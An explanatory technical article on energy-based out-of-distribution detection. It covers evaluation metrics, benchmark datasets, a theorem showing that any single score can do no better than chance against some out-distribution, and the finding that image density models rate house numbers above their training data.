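# Why energy-based out-of-distribution scores have no guaranteed advantage without assumptions about which out-distributions matter

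## What an out-of-distribution detector does and how it is measured

Out-of-distribution detection means identifying inputs that are unlike a machine-learning model's training data. A detector computes a score for each input and rejects the input if the score is low. Energy-based detectors derive the score from an energy function, a learned function with low values for inputs that are likely under the model. An energy score can separate one pair of image collections almost perfectly and do worse than chance on another, and much of this difference depends on which inputs a researcher counts as "out".

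Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie. The classifier has no category for faces, so it will name some dish, possibly with great confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network that classifies handwritten digits, and the network gave its chosen digit a probability of 91% on average. Because the output contains no sign of the problem, a separate out-of-distribution detector is meant to accept or reject each input before anyone relies on the answer.

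Let P be the in-distribution, from which the training data come, and let Q be an out-distribution, meaning any other distribution from which a test input may come. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) frames the task as a statistical test on a single input x. The null hypothesis is that x came from P, and the alternative is that x came from some Q. The detector has only one input to work with because a classifier in use needs a decision on each input as it arrives. Given a thousand inputs from the same source, a statistician could compare their average or spread with the training data. The alternative is a whole collection of distributions, and the task as stated does not limit which out-distributions that collection contains.

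### Density, energy and the constant that drops out

An old proposal is to reject inputs from regions where training data are rare. Christopher Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994) treated novel inputs as an important source of error in neural networks and described a quantitative measure of novelty, which Bishop tested on monitoring oil flow in pipelines. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) describes the modern form, which is to fit a density model to the training inputs and refuse to predict where the fitted density falls below a threshold. The reasoning is that the classifier probably saw too few examples there to have learned anything reliable.

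A density p(x) measures how much probability a distribution places near the point x, per unit of volume. It has to be integrated over a region to give a probability, and it can exceed 1. For example, a variable spread evenly between 0 and 0.1 has density 10 throughout that interval. A low density at x means that few samples fall near x compared with an equally large region where the density is higher, but it does not give the probability that x is out-of-distribution.

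An energy function offers a convenient way to write a density down. Let E(x) be any function that assigns a real number to each input. Then

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z,

where Z, the normalising constant, is the integral of exp(−E(x)) over all possible inputs (for inputs with finitely many values, the sum). Dividing by Z makes the total probability equal to 1. Low energy means high density, and an input with energy 2 has e³, or about 20, times the density of an input with energy 5.

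For images nobody can compute Z directly. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible values, and the count of such images runs to about 7,400 digits. Fortunately a detector has no need of Z. Taking logarithms gives

log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z,

and log Z is the same for every x. Subtracting one constant from all the scores cannot change their order, so −E(x) ranks inputs exactly as the density does. The same goes for the decision to reject. A rule that rejects x when p(x) falls below some level k is also a rule that rejects x when −E(x) falls below log k + log Z, and whoever sets the threshold by looking at the scores of known inputs never has to work out that second number. The constant comes back when one compares densities from two different models, since each has its own Z, or when one fits a model by maximising the density of the data. For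 ranking under one fixed model it can be forgotten.

Almost any score can serve as −E(x) in the formula, and p(x) will be a valid density as long as the integral is finite. Whether p(x) resembles the density of P depends on how E was obtained. Researchers train an energy model so that exp(−E(x)) approximates the density of the data, whereas they compute the logit energy score from an ordinary classifier, without fitting a density.

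Such a classifier produces a real number, called a logit, for each of its K classes. The softmax function turns the logits f₁, …, f_K into probabilities, giving class y the probability exp(f_y) / Σ exp(f_i). Logits of 3, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The largest probability, here 0.84, is the softmax confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline score for detection, and later authors have compared their methods with it. The logit energy score instead uses the logarithm of the sum Σ exp(f_i).

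The support of a distribution is the set of inputs that it can produce. If the supports of P and Q do not overlap, the true density of P is positive on every input from P and zero on every input from Q, so ranking by that density separates them perfectly. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath think this is usually the case with image datasets. For example, one would not expect a distribution of animal and vehicle images ever to produce a house number. But a working detector uses an estimate of the density, which may well be positive where the true density is zero.

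### AUROC and FPR95

To test a detector, researchers take inputs from P that the model did not see in training, add inputs from some chosen Q, and measure how well the score separates the two groups. The most common summary is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random out-of-distribution input, with ties counting as half.

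Suppose three in-distribution inputs score 5, 4 and 2, and two out-of-distribution inputs score 3 and 1. Pairing each in-distribution input with each out-of-distribution input gives six pairs. The in-distribution score is higher in every pair except 2 and 3, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

The area under the curve that gives the measure its name is the same number. The curve plots the share of in-distribution inputs accepted against the share of out-of-distribution inputs accepted, as the threshold falls from a value so high that the detector accepts nothing. After the scores 5 and 4, the detector has accepted two thirds of the in-distribution inputs and none of the out-of-distribution inputs. It then accepts the 3, which is half of the out-of-distribution group, then the 2, which is the last in-distribution input, and finally the 1, which is the other out-of-distribution input. The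 area under the steps is therefore ½ × ⅔ + ½ × 1, or 5/6.

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level. A detector that ignored its input and drew scores at random would get 0.5, and so would any score with the same distribution under P and Q. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the score carries information but tends to rank inputs in the wrong order. If the two outside inputs in the example scored 7 and 6, the AUROC would be 0. Reversing the sign of the score would turn an AUROC of a into 1 − a, but knowing whether to reverse it requires knowing which Q to expect. The reversed detector would accept outside inputs with very low scores, which the original rejected.

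The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a score can be badly off in absolute level and still rank inputs well. For example, Hendrycks and Gimpel found that softmax confidence separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 0.90, even though the digit classifier was 91% confident about the noise. This was because the network tended to be even more confident about real digits.

The AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so computing it doesn't require choosing one. A deployed detector does need a threshold to decide which inputs to accept. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, choose it using only in-distribution data, so that a high fraction of in-distribution inputs are accepted. This is sensible because data from P are available and data from the future Q are not. The designer therefore controls how often the detector rejects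 inputs from P, but how often it accepts inputs from Q depends on Q.

FPR95 measures that other error at the threshold where the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. It is the share of out-of-distribution inputs that the detector also accepts at that threshold, so lower is better. A score with no information has an FPR95 of 0.95, which *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, also describes as uninformative. In the small example, accepting 95% of three inputs means accepting all three, so the threshold is 2. The detector then also accepts the outside input with score 3, and FPR95 is one half.

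Papers use the name FPR95 for two different quantities. Liu and colleagues count in-distribution inputs as the positives, which gives the definition above, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) does the same. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large standardised benchmark, and *What Information Matters?* (2026) instead count out-of-distribution inputs as the positives. Their FPR95 is the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector wrongly rejects when it catches 95% of the out-of-distribution ones. On the five scores above, this second definition gives one third instead of one half. The AUROC is the same under either convention.

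Neither number depends on how often foreign inputs occur. If 100 of 100,000 inputs are foreign, a detector with a respectable FPR95 of 10% under the first definition rejects 90 of them. It also rejects 4,995 legitimate inputs, so fewer than 2% of the inputs it rejects are foreign. *What Information Matters?* warns for this reason that the AUROC can look too good when foreign inputs are rare.

### The datasets, and what counts as "out"

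Most of the evidence about energy scores comes from a few public image collections. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, six of animals and four of vehicles. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same size, divided among a hundred classes such as apples, wolves and wardrobes. Alex Krizhevsky, who made both with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, describes them as labelled subsets of 80 Million Tiny Images. SVHN, introduced by Netzer, Wang and colleagues (2011) in *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning*, contains digits cut from photographs of house numbers. Textures, from Cimpoi, Maji and colleagues (2014), contains images of surfaces and patterns grouped under 47 descriptive terms such as "striped" and "scaly". *Neuron Activation Coverage* (2023) counts 5,640 images in it. Places365 contains photographs of scenes in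 365 categories. LSUN also contains scenes, including bedrooms and churches, and CelebA contains portraits of celebrities.

Each of these collections is "out" only relative to the data a model was trained on. The usual protocol trains a model on one of them, which serves as P, and uses the others as Q. In the CIFAR-10 test of *OpenOOD v1.5*, the model trains on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. The detector must then distinguish 9,000 held-out CIFAR-10 images from those of six other datasets, and it is scored separately on each dataset. *OpenOOD v1.5* divides the six into a near group, which includes CIFAR-100, and a far group, which includes SVHN, Textures and Places365. It removes 1,305 images from Places365 because their content overlaps with CIFAR's, and it excludes a resized version of LSUN because its images contain artifacts that make detection trivial.

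For a CIFAR-10 model, CIFAR-100 is a much harder test than SVHN. Both CIFAR sets come from the same parent collection, so their images are alike in resolution, colour and framing. A detector has to rely on what the object is, and objects in the two sets can be very similar. Krizhevsky notes that neither the automobile class nor the truck class of CIFAR-10 includes pickup trucks, which have their own class in CIFAR-100. A photograph of a pickup truck is therefore out-of-distribution because of how the classes were defined, while a photograph of a somewhat larger truck is in-distribution. SVHN's house numbers differ from CIFAR-10 images in both subject and low-level statistics, so a score that responds to either difference will detect them.

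The gap persists in recent detectors. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution, its detector reaches an AUROC of 0.9997 and an FPR95 of 0.06% on SVHN, but an AUROC of 0.918 and an FPR95 of 37% on CIFAR-100. The gap also appears in text. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a model on *Wall Street Journal* text to label parts of speech. Softmax confidence detected words from tweets with an AUROC of 0.80, but words from weblogs, whose style is closer to a newspaper's, with an AUROC of only 0.61.

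An input can be "out" because of its label or its appearance. Yang and colleagues call a change in the classes a semantic shift and a change in the look of the inputs a covariate shift, and they report that most work in the field aims to detect the first. If only semantic shifts count, a detector should accept a blurred photograph of a dog, because it still shows a dog. A density score doesn't separate the two kinds of shift. If blurred photographs were rare in training, their density is low and the rule rejects them. When *OpenOOD v1.5* kept the same detectors but counted corrupted and restyled images of known classes as in-distribution, the AUROC of most detectors on the near group fell by more than 10% on ImageNet-1K, a dataset of a thousand everyday categories.

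Every published figure therefore depends on the choice of Q, including the averages that papers use to rank methods. If a mean covers one near dataset and one far dataset of digits, adding a second digit dataset will raise it without improving the detector. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes that several existing methods show strong biases towards particular datasets, and that its own method is not the best on every dataset.

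An energy score has a stronger theoretical basis than most scores, because a well-fitted energy ranks inputs exactly as their density does. But without assumptions about Q, it is not guaranteed to beat other scores, such as softmax confidence, or even chance. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath proved that this holds even when P is known exactly.

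## A perfect density score that does no better than chance

To illustrate their proof, Zhang and colleagues use a distribution so simple that nobody has to estimate it. P is the standard Gaussian in the plane, so an input is a pair (x₁, x₂) of independent numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Its density is

p(x) = exp(−(x₁² + x₂²)/2) / 2π.

The energy is therefore E(x) = (x₁² + x₂²)/2, half the squared distance from the origin, and Z is 2π. This energy is exact, so no failure below can come from a badly fitted model.

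The score depends on an input's distance from the origin and not on its direction. Inputs with the same score therefore form a circle around the origin, called a level set.

### Same distance, different direction

The quadrant distribution Q is an out-distribution built by drawing a random point from P and flipping the sign of x₂ if the coordinates have opposite signs. So (1, −2) becomes (1, 2), while a point already at (1, 2) stays there. Q produces points only in the first and third quadrants, whereas P puts half of its points in the other two.

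Zhang and colleagues build another out-distribution, R, by moving each point from P onto the line x₁ = x₂ without changing its distance from the origin. A point (x₁, x₂) moves to (z, z), where z² = (x₁² + x₂²)/2, so (3, 1) moves to about (2.24, 2.24).

Both constructions keep every point on its circle, so the score has exactly the same distribution under P, Q and R. A random input from P outscores a random input from Q or R half the time. The AUROC is therefore exactly 0.5 and the FPR95 is 0.95, even though the score uses the true density. Any other score computed from the density alone performs no better, including the distance between −log p(x) and its average over the training data, which Nalisnick and colleagues proposed in 2019 as a remedy for failures of the density.

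R is nevertheless easy to detect. The score |x₁ − x₂| is 0 for every point from R and positive with probability 1 for a point from P, so its AUROC against R is 1. A designer who knew that foreign inputs would lie on the diagonal could use this score, but the density of P provides no basis for choosing it.

No score can do that well against the quadrant distribution Q. Half of P's points land in the first and third quadrants, where they follow the same distribution as Q's points, so any score ranks them above Q's points half the time on average. At best, a score ranks the other half of P's points above all of Q's, so the highest possible AUROC is ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = 0.75, which the score −x₁x₂ achieves.

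### Narrower and wider Gaussians

An exact density can also do worse than chance. Keep P as it is, and let the out-distribution be a Gaussian with the same centre whose coordinates are σ times as spread out. (This example is not in the paper by Zhang and colleagues, but it takes only a few lines.)

Under P, the energy exceeds t when the point lies outside the circle of radius √(2t). The probability of that is the integral of r·exp(−r²/2) from √(2t) to infinity, which equals exp(−t). So the energy of a point from P is an exponential random variable with mean 1. Multiplying both coordinates by σ multiplies the energy by σ², which makes the energy of an outside point exponential with mean σ². The input from P has the higher score when it has the lower energy, and hence

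AUROC = ∫₀^∞ exp(−t) · exp(−t/σ²) dt = σ² / (1 + σ²).

Doubling the spread gives an AUROC of 4/5, or 0.8. Halving it gives 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. The narrow Gaussian's points cluster near the origin, where P's density is highest, although P rarely produces points there because the region is small. The effect is stronger in higher dimensions, with an AUROC against the narrow Gaussian of about 0.10 in four dimensions and about 0.002 in twenty.

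When Q is known, the best score is the likelihood ratio p(x)/q(x) (Neyman and Pearson, 1933). With the wide Gaussian as Q, this ratio falls with distance from the origin, so it ranks inputs in the same order as the density p(x). With the narrow Gaussian as Q, the ratio rises with distance. The two ratios rank inputs in opposite orders, so the best score for one Q is the worse of the two for the other, even though both use the exact density of P.

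Zhang and colleagues infer from the same result that a misfitted model can detect Q better than the true density does. It does so whenever its density is proportional to p(x)/q(x) and ranks inputs differently from the true density.

### The theorem and its proof

Proposition 1 of Zhang and colleagues extends the circle example to any score. Let φ be a score, possibly one computed with full knowledge of P. Suppose that, with positive probability, P produces scores that do not determine the input x. In the paper's terms, the conditional distribution of x given φ(x) is not degenerate for these scores, meaning that its probability is not all on one point. Then there is a distribution Q, different from P, whose inputs the detector rejects exactly as often as P's at every threshold. The detector's power against Q, which is the share of Q's inputs it rejects, therefore equals its false positive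 rate, which is the share of P's inputs it wrongly rejects.

One can draw an input from P in two stages: first draw a score, then draw an input from the level set of that score. The proof leaves the first stage alone and changes the second. For each score in the set, pick a part A of the level set whose conditional probability a lies strictly between 0 and 1. The non-degeneracy condition guarantees that such a part exists. Multiply the probability of A by a number λ between 0 and 1, leave the rest of the level set as it was, and divide everything by λa + 1 − a so that the total is 1 again. The share of A is now

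λa / (λa + 1 − a),

which is smaller than a. If a is 1/2 and λ is 1/3, for example, the share drops from 1/2 to 1/4.

The resulting distribution Q differs from P because it produces inputs from the chosen parts less often, but the score has the same distribution under both. Any rule based only on the score therefore rejects the same share of each, so power equals the false positive rate, the ROC curve is the diagonal and the AUROC is 0.5.

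The quadrant distribution is the limiting case in which A is the part of each circle in the second and fourth quadrants and λ is 0. In the proof, λ is above 0, so Q can still produce every input that P can, but in different proportions. A fair die is a discrete example. Its exact probability function gives every face the same score, 1/6, so we can't use this score to distinguish a single throw of the fair die from a throw of any loaded one.

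The argument applies however φ was obtained, whether it is the energy of a trained energy model, the logit energy score, softmax confidence or the exact log density. Better training changes the shape of the level sets, but it doesn't reduce them to single points. A designer can't get around the condition with a continuous score that gives each input its own value, because no continuous function from the plane, or from any higher-dimensional space, to the real numbers is one-to-one. On a computer, a 32-bit number can take about 4.3 billion values, far fewer than the number of possible small images, so many images must share a score.

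*GradPCA* (2025) proves a similar result without the condition, for a detector that accepts or rejects inputs using a fixed threshold. If inputs from P and Q arrive equally often, the error rate is ½(1 + P(rejected) − Q(rejected)), where P(rejected) and Q(rejected) are the shares of P's and Q's inputs that the detector rejects. If the detector accepts every input from Q, then Q(rejected) is zero and the error rate is at least one half. This proof is shorter, but its Q depends on the threshold, whereas Proposition 1 gives a single Q for which the detector does no better than chance at any threshold.

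The idea predates the deep-learning literature on out-of-distribution detection. *On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification* (El-Yaniv and Nisenson, 2010) treats detection as a game in which the detector's designer knows P exactly. The designer sets a probability of rejection for each input, and may reject at most a share δ of P's inputs. An adversary who knows the rule then picks Q. If the rule is deterministic, the adversary sends only inputs that it accepts, and the detector catches nothing. If the rule is randomised, the designer gets the best guarantee by using the same rejection probability, δ, for every input that P can produce, so a detector with a 5% false alarm rate catches 5% of the adversary's inputs.

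El-Yaniv and Nisenson also ask when rejecting the least likely inputs is the right policy. Suppose there are three possible inputs, with probabilities 0.06, 0.09 and 0.85 under P, and the designer may reject at most 10% of P's inputs. The rule can then reject either of the first two inputs, but not both. If Q gives the three inputs probabilities 0.01, 0.02 and 0.97, rejecting the first catches 1% of inputs from Q and rejecting the second catches 2%, so the low-density rule, which rejects the first, does worse.

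The low-density rule provably has the best worst case among deterministic rules if the adversary has a rich enough set of distributions to choose from. Roughly, if the adversary can favour the likelier of two inputs under P, it must also be able to favour the less likely one at least as strongly, and it must be able to swap inputs that are equally likely under P. The set of all distributions meets these conditions. But every deterministic rule has a guaranteed catch of zero against that set, so the low-density rule is optimal there only in the sense that no other deterministic rule does better.

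### Why no score wins everywhere

Proposition 1 shows only that each score fails on some Q. A short calculation shows further that if two scores rank P's inputs differently, neither is at least as good as the other on every Q. The calculation needs only the definition of the AUROC and is not taken from Zhang and colleagues.

Let r(y) be the probability that a random input from P has a higher score than y. The AUROC against Q is then the mean of r(y) over inputs y drawn from Q. Medical statisticians call r(y) the placement value of y. *Statistical Evaluation of Medical Tests* (2020) explains that this value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 when P and Q are identical, and that its cumulative distribution function is the ROC curve.

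Now let y also come from P. Two independent draws from the same distribution are equally likely to have the higher score, provided there are no ties. So the mean of r under P is 1/2 for every scoring function.

If the functions r₁ and r₂ of two scores differ with positive probability under P, each score has a higher AUROC than the other for some Q. Both functions have mean 1/2 under P, so r₁ − r₂ has mean zero. It must therefore be positive on some inputs and negative on others, and both sets have positive probability under P. The first score has the higher AUROC when Q is confined to inputs where r₁ is larger, and the second does when Q is confined to inputs where r₂ is larger.

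For the Gaussian example, the table compares the exact log density with |x₁ − x₂|, a score that rates points farther from the diagonal as more typical of P.

| Out-distribution | AUROC of the exact log density | AUROC of the distance from the diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| Quadrant distribution Q | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Diagonal distribution R | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian with half the spread | 0.20 | 0.70 |
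| Gaussian with twice the spread | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Points very close to (2, −2) | 0.98 | below 0.01 |

The distance column can be computed by rotating the axes by 45 degrees. Under P, the rotated coordinates u = (x₁ − x₂)/√2 and v = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 are again independent standard Gaussians, and the score amounts to |u|. The quadrant distribution keeps only points with |u| smaller than |v|, so its score has the same distribution as the smaller of two independent draws of |u| under P. A point from P scores lower than a quadrant point only if its |u| is the smallest of three such draws, which happens a third of the time, so the AUROC is 2/3. For a Gaussian out-distribution with σ times the spread of P, the AUROC is 1 − (2/π)·arctan σ.

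Over the first four rows, distance from the diagonal has a mean AUROC of 0.67, against 0.50 for the exact density, even though no one would propose it as a score for a Gaussian. Adding the last row reverses the ranking, with means of 0.53 for the distance and 0.60 for the density.

If a share w of the outside inputs comes from Q₁ and the rest from Q₂, the AUROC against the mixture is w times the AUROC against Q₁ plus (1 − w) times the AUROC against Q₂, because the AUROC is a mean of r over the mixture. An unweighted average over five test datasets is the AUROC against an out-distribution that draws from each of the five equally often. A researcher who reports this average has chosen equal weights, whether or not a deployed system would meet outside inputs in those proportions.

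The rule also implies that however one divides P into parts, a score's AUROCs against the parts, weighted by their probabilities, average to 1/2. A score that does better than 1/2 against one part must therefore do worse than 1/2 against another. For example, P is an equal mixture of the quadrant distribution Q and its mirror image, which occupies the second and fourth quadrants. The distance score gets 2/3 against Q, so it must get 1/3 against the mirror image.

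### Supports, plausible intruders and larger samples

The budget applies only to inputs that P can produce. For the exact density, r(y) is 1 whenever y lies outside the support of P, so the AUROC is still 1 if the two distributions have disjoint supports. Zhang and colleagues concede that nobody can test whether two image datasets meet this condition.

They also state in Proposition 2 that every test makes some errors when Q can produce inputs in the support of P. The quadrant distribution, with its ceiling of 0.75, is an example. But the proposition fails for the diagonal distribution R. P has positive density at every point of the diagonal, yet |x₁ − x₂| separates R from P without error, because the diagonal has no area and P therefore produces points on it with probability zero. The proposition does hold when Q has a density or the inputs are discrete.

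Proposition 1 proves that a bad Q exists, but a detector may never encounter one in practice. The Q in the proof only redistributes probability among inputs that P already produces. For a classifier of animal photographs, that could mean the same kinds of photographs in unusual proportions, and it is doubtful that the detector should reject them.

*GradPCA* makes a related objection to the probabilistic view. The ideal detector for a known pair rejects x when Q's density there exceeds P's, so the same photograph can be in-distribution for one choice of Q and out-of-distribution for another, even though the classifier's answer to it never changes. The paper proposes to count an input as out-of-distribution only if it lies outside the support of P, which it takes to be the inputs that the model can classify correctly. This definition is sensible, but it is also an assumption about which out-distributions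 matter. Under that assumption, the exact density identifies out-of-distribution inputs because it is zero outside the support. A fitted score may fail, because its level sets may also contain inputs from outside the support. If every level set does, a Q that lies entirely outside the support can produce the same distribution of scores as P.

The bad cases are plausible in security work too. El-Yaniv and Nisenson consider an intruder who has watched legitimate users for a while. The intruder would imitate the most common behaviour, and might stick to it more closely than the users do. That would be like the narrow Gaussian case, where the density score's AUROC is below one half.

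The theorem also doesn't rule out tests that examine many inputs at once. Twenty points from the quadrant distribution all avoid the second and fourth quadrants, which twenty points from P would do about once in a million tries. Kernel two-sample tests compare two samples through a similarity function, and with a suitable function and large enough samples they can distinguish any two different distributions, as *Compress Then Test* (2023) notes. *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2025) proves that the power of its own test tends to 1 as the sample size grows, against any fixed Q other than P, under conditions on the kernel and on the moments of the distributions. A test in *A Kernelized Stein Discrepancy for Goodness-of-fit Tests and Model Evaluation* (2016) compares a sample with a model without needing the model's normalising constant, so an energy function is enough to specify the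 model.

But these tests need a batch of inputs from one source, so they can't be used to classify a single photograph. Also, power that tends to 1 against each fixed Q doesn't guarantee that one sample size is enough for every Q.

### The comparison with Wolpert's theorems

Results of this kind are often called "no free lunch" results, after theorems by David Wolpert. In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996), he compared algorithms by their errors on inputs outside the training set. For common error measures, any algorithm A beats an algorithm B in as many situations, suitably weighted, as B beats A. This holds even if A picks the candidate model that did best on held-out data and B picks the one that did worst.

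*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the mechanism with a toy example. On three successive mornings, someone guesses whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the previous days. There are eight possible histories. Any guessing rule makes no errors in one history, one error in three, two errors in three and three errors in one. If all eight histories are equally likely, every rule has an expected error rate of 1/2.

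The weak point is the condition that all histories get equal weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that this amounts to assuming a world in which past mornings carry no information about the next one, so it is no surprise that no rule learns anything there. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) replies to such readings that he uses the uniform distribution as a tool for proving results and does not advocate it.

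Proposition 1 doesn't average over anything, so this dispute doesn't affect it. It also involves no learning. Wolpert's algorithms must predict what their training data don't determine, whereas the detector in Proposition 1 may have complete information about P and lack only Q. The closer parallel is a weaker theorem that Sterkenburg and Grünwald prefer, which doesn't use averaging. Under this theorem, every algorithm that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. Likewise, in the Gaussian example, the density fails on R and the distance from the diagonal succeeds.

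The budget of 1/2 looks more like Wolpert's original theorem, because gains and losses cancel in an average. But the budget's weights are the probabilities of P's own inputs, so it doesn't require the assumption that all problems are equally common. The budget doesn't predict how well a score will do in practice, because the out-distributions that a detector meets need not occur with those weights. If they put more weight on the regions where a score does well, its advantage is real.

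Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that a learning algorithm that takes an explicit model as input, alongside the data, can be justified relative to that model. Similarly, a guarantee for a detector would be relative to a declared family of out-distributions. When the detector must also learn P from examples, a similar restriction is necessary, because Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that uniform guarantees are impossible if the collection of possible pairs of P and Q is rich enough.

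### Several statistics in place of one

If one number loses too much information, an obvious response is to compute more numbers. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) starts from an extension of Proposition 1. Under the same condition, there are two out-distributions, Q₁ and Q₂, that differ from P and from each other, yet the score has the same distribution under all three. The proof splits each level set into a part A and the remainder, as before. Q₁ multiplies the probability of A by λ, Q₂ does the same to the remainder, and both then rescale so that each level set keeps its total probability. If A's share of a level set under P is a = 1/2 and λ = 1/3, its share is 1/4 under Q₁ and 3/4 under Q₂.

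This adds little mathematically, because each value of λ in the original proof already gives a different Q, and the quadrant and diagonal distributions were already a pair that cannot be told apart by density. It matters more in practice, where someone who knows that an input is foreign may also want to know whether it is a corrupted image to clean up or a new kind of object to learn. A single score can fail to distinguish these two kinds of input even when it separates both from P.

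The DISC method uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. It adds noise to the input image at several strengths, removes the noise, and compares the noisy and denoised versions on measures such as pixel error, perceptual similarity and texture. This produces a long list of numbers for each image.

Proposition 1 also applies to this method, because the method reduces each input to a single number. Jaziri and colleagues feed the list to an Isolation Forest, an algorithm that returns one anomaly score, and use that score to decide whether the input is in or out of distribution.

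Keeping the numbers separate would not be enough either. In the plane, a detector that uses both the log density and the distance from the diagonal does detect R. But each pair of values typically still belongs to four mirror-image points, and an out-distribution that puts the probability of all four on the same one gives the two numbers the same joint distribution as under P. More statistics make the level sets smaller, so a bad Q has to match P in more respects. In the limit, the detector retains the whole input and the non-degeneracy condition fails. Even then, it has to accept some inputs and reject others, and the argument in *GradPCA* gives a Q made up of accepted inputs.

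The experiments by Jaziri and colleagues are consistent with this. With CIFAR-10 as P and five out-distributions, including flipped images, butterflies and handwritten digits, DISC had a mean AUROC of 0.826. The logit energy score had 0.819, and Mahalanobis, a distance-based score, did better than both with 0.842. With ImageNet as P and another five out-distributions, DISC had 0.740, while the logit energy score was close to chance at 0.506.

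DISC had a much clearer lead at naming the type of shift. A small network that received the DISC numbers identified the source of a CIFAR-10 test image 71% of the time, compared with 43% when it received only the logit energy score. It also reached 71% when it received the scores of all the rival detectors together, so on this test most of the gain came from having several numbers rather than from the diffusion model. On ImageNet the same comparison favoured DISC, 62% to 34%. In both cases the network had trained on labelled examples from every out-distribution in the test.

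## Image density models that rate house numbers above their own training data

The bad out-distributions in the plane are artificial, but ordinary image datasets can produce the same failure. Nalisnick and colleagues found this in 2018 when they fitted density models to CIFAR-10 and scored images from SVHN. The models assigned higher densities to SVHN's house numbers than to the animals and vehicles in the training set.

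Most of the experiments used Glow, a normalizing flow. A flow turns an image into a list of numbers through a series of reversible steps, and training adjusts the steps until the numbers look like independent draws from a Gaussian. The Gaussian density of these numbers and the amount the steps stretch or squeeze the space around the image together give the image's exact density under the model. In the notation used so far, a flow is an energy model with E(x) = −log p(x) and Z = 1.

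An input's likelihood is the density a model assigns to it. Papers often report image likelihoods in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image, so fewer bits mean a higher density. Glow trained on CIFAR-10 assigned 3.46 bits per dimension to held-out CIFAR-10 images and 2.39 to SVHN house numbers. Each image has 3,072 values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image, and a typical SVHN image has about 2^3,300 times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 image.

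Such a model is much worse than chance at detecting house numbers as out-of-distribution. *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl et al., 2019) reports an AUROC of 0.05 for Glow on SVHN. Glow is close to chance on CIFAR-100 and CelebA, at 0.55 and 0.57.

The same thing happens with Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing, and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A Glow model trained on the clothing used 2.96 bits per dimension for new clothing images and 1.83 for digits. Zhang and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.097 on this pair over five training runs of PixelCNN++, a model that predicts each pixel from the ones before it.

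Nalisnick and colleagues ruled out several easy explanations. The failure also appeared in PixelCNN and in variational autoencoders, which compress an image and reconstruct it. Averaging five Glow models didn't remove it, and CIFAR-10 never had the higher likelihood during training. *WAIC, but Why?* (2018) independently reported the same failures. However, a Glow trained on SVHN doesn't assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10.

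Researchers still disagree about whether a perfect model would also rate house numbers above CIFAR-10 images. House numbers may have a high density under the distribution that produced CIFAR-10, or their true density may be zero, in which case the fitted models overestimate it.

### Simple images get high likelihoods

Nalisnick and colleagues noticed that the pixel values of SVHN have roughly the same mean as those of CIFAR-10 but a smaller variance, and wrote that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. For flows that stretch space equally around every image, an approximate calculation from these variances predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, whatever the fitted parameters are. Moving all pixel values towards mid-grey also raised the likelihood of both datasets. This closely resembles the case of the narrow Gaussian.

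Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, scored a dozen datasets with a single Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. Images of a single colour received the highest likelihoods, followed by three datasets with plain black backgrounds, and random noise received the lowest. They then averaged the pixels of noise images over larger and larger blocks until each image was one flat colour, and the likelihood rose steadily as the blocks grew.

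An image's complexity can be measured by its file size after lossless compression. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between this size and the likelihood was below −0.9. A detector that used the negative file size as its score would need no trained model and could perform about the same as one that used the likelihood.

Their remedy is to add the compressed length back, which gives the score

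log₂ p(x) + L(x),

where L(x) is the number of bits in the compressed file. With this score, Glow's AUROC against SVHN went from 0.083 to 0.950, and against CIFAR-100 from 0.58 to 0.74. With PixelCNN++ the gain on CIFAR-100 was only from 0.526 to 0.535, and on Tiny ImageNet, a set of everyday photographs, the AUROC fell from 0.64 to 0.59.

Serrà and colleagues point out that the corrected score is a likelihood ratio. A compressor that needs L(x) bits for an image x implicitly assigns it probability 2^(−L(x)), so the score compares the fitted density with the compressor's distribution, which stands in for Q. This helps detect house numbers and flat colours, which compress well, but helps less with photographs that compress about as well as the training data.

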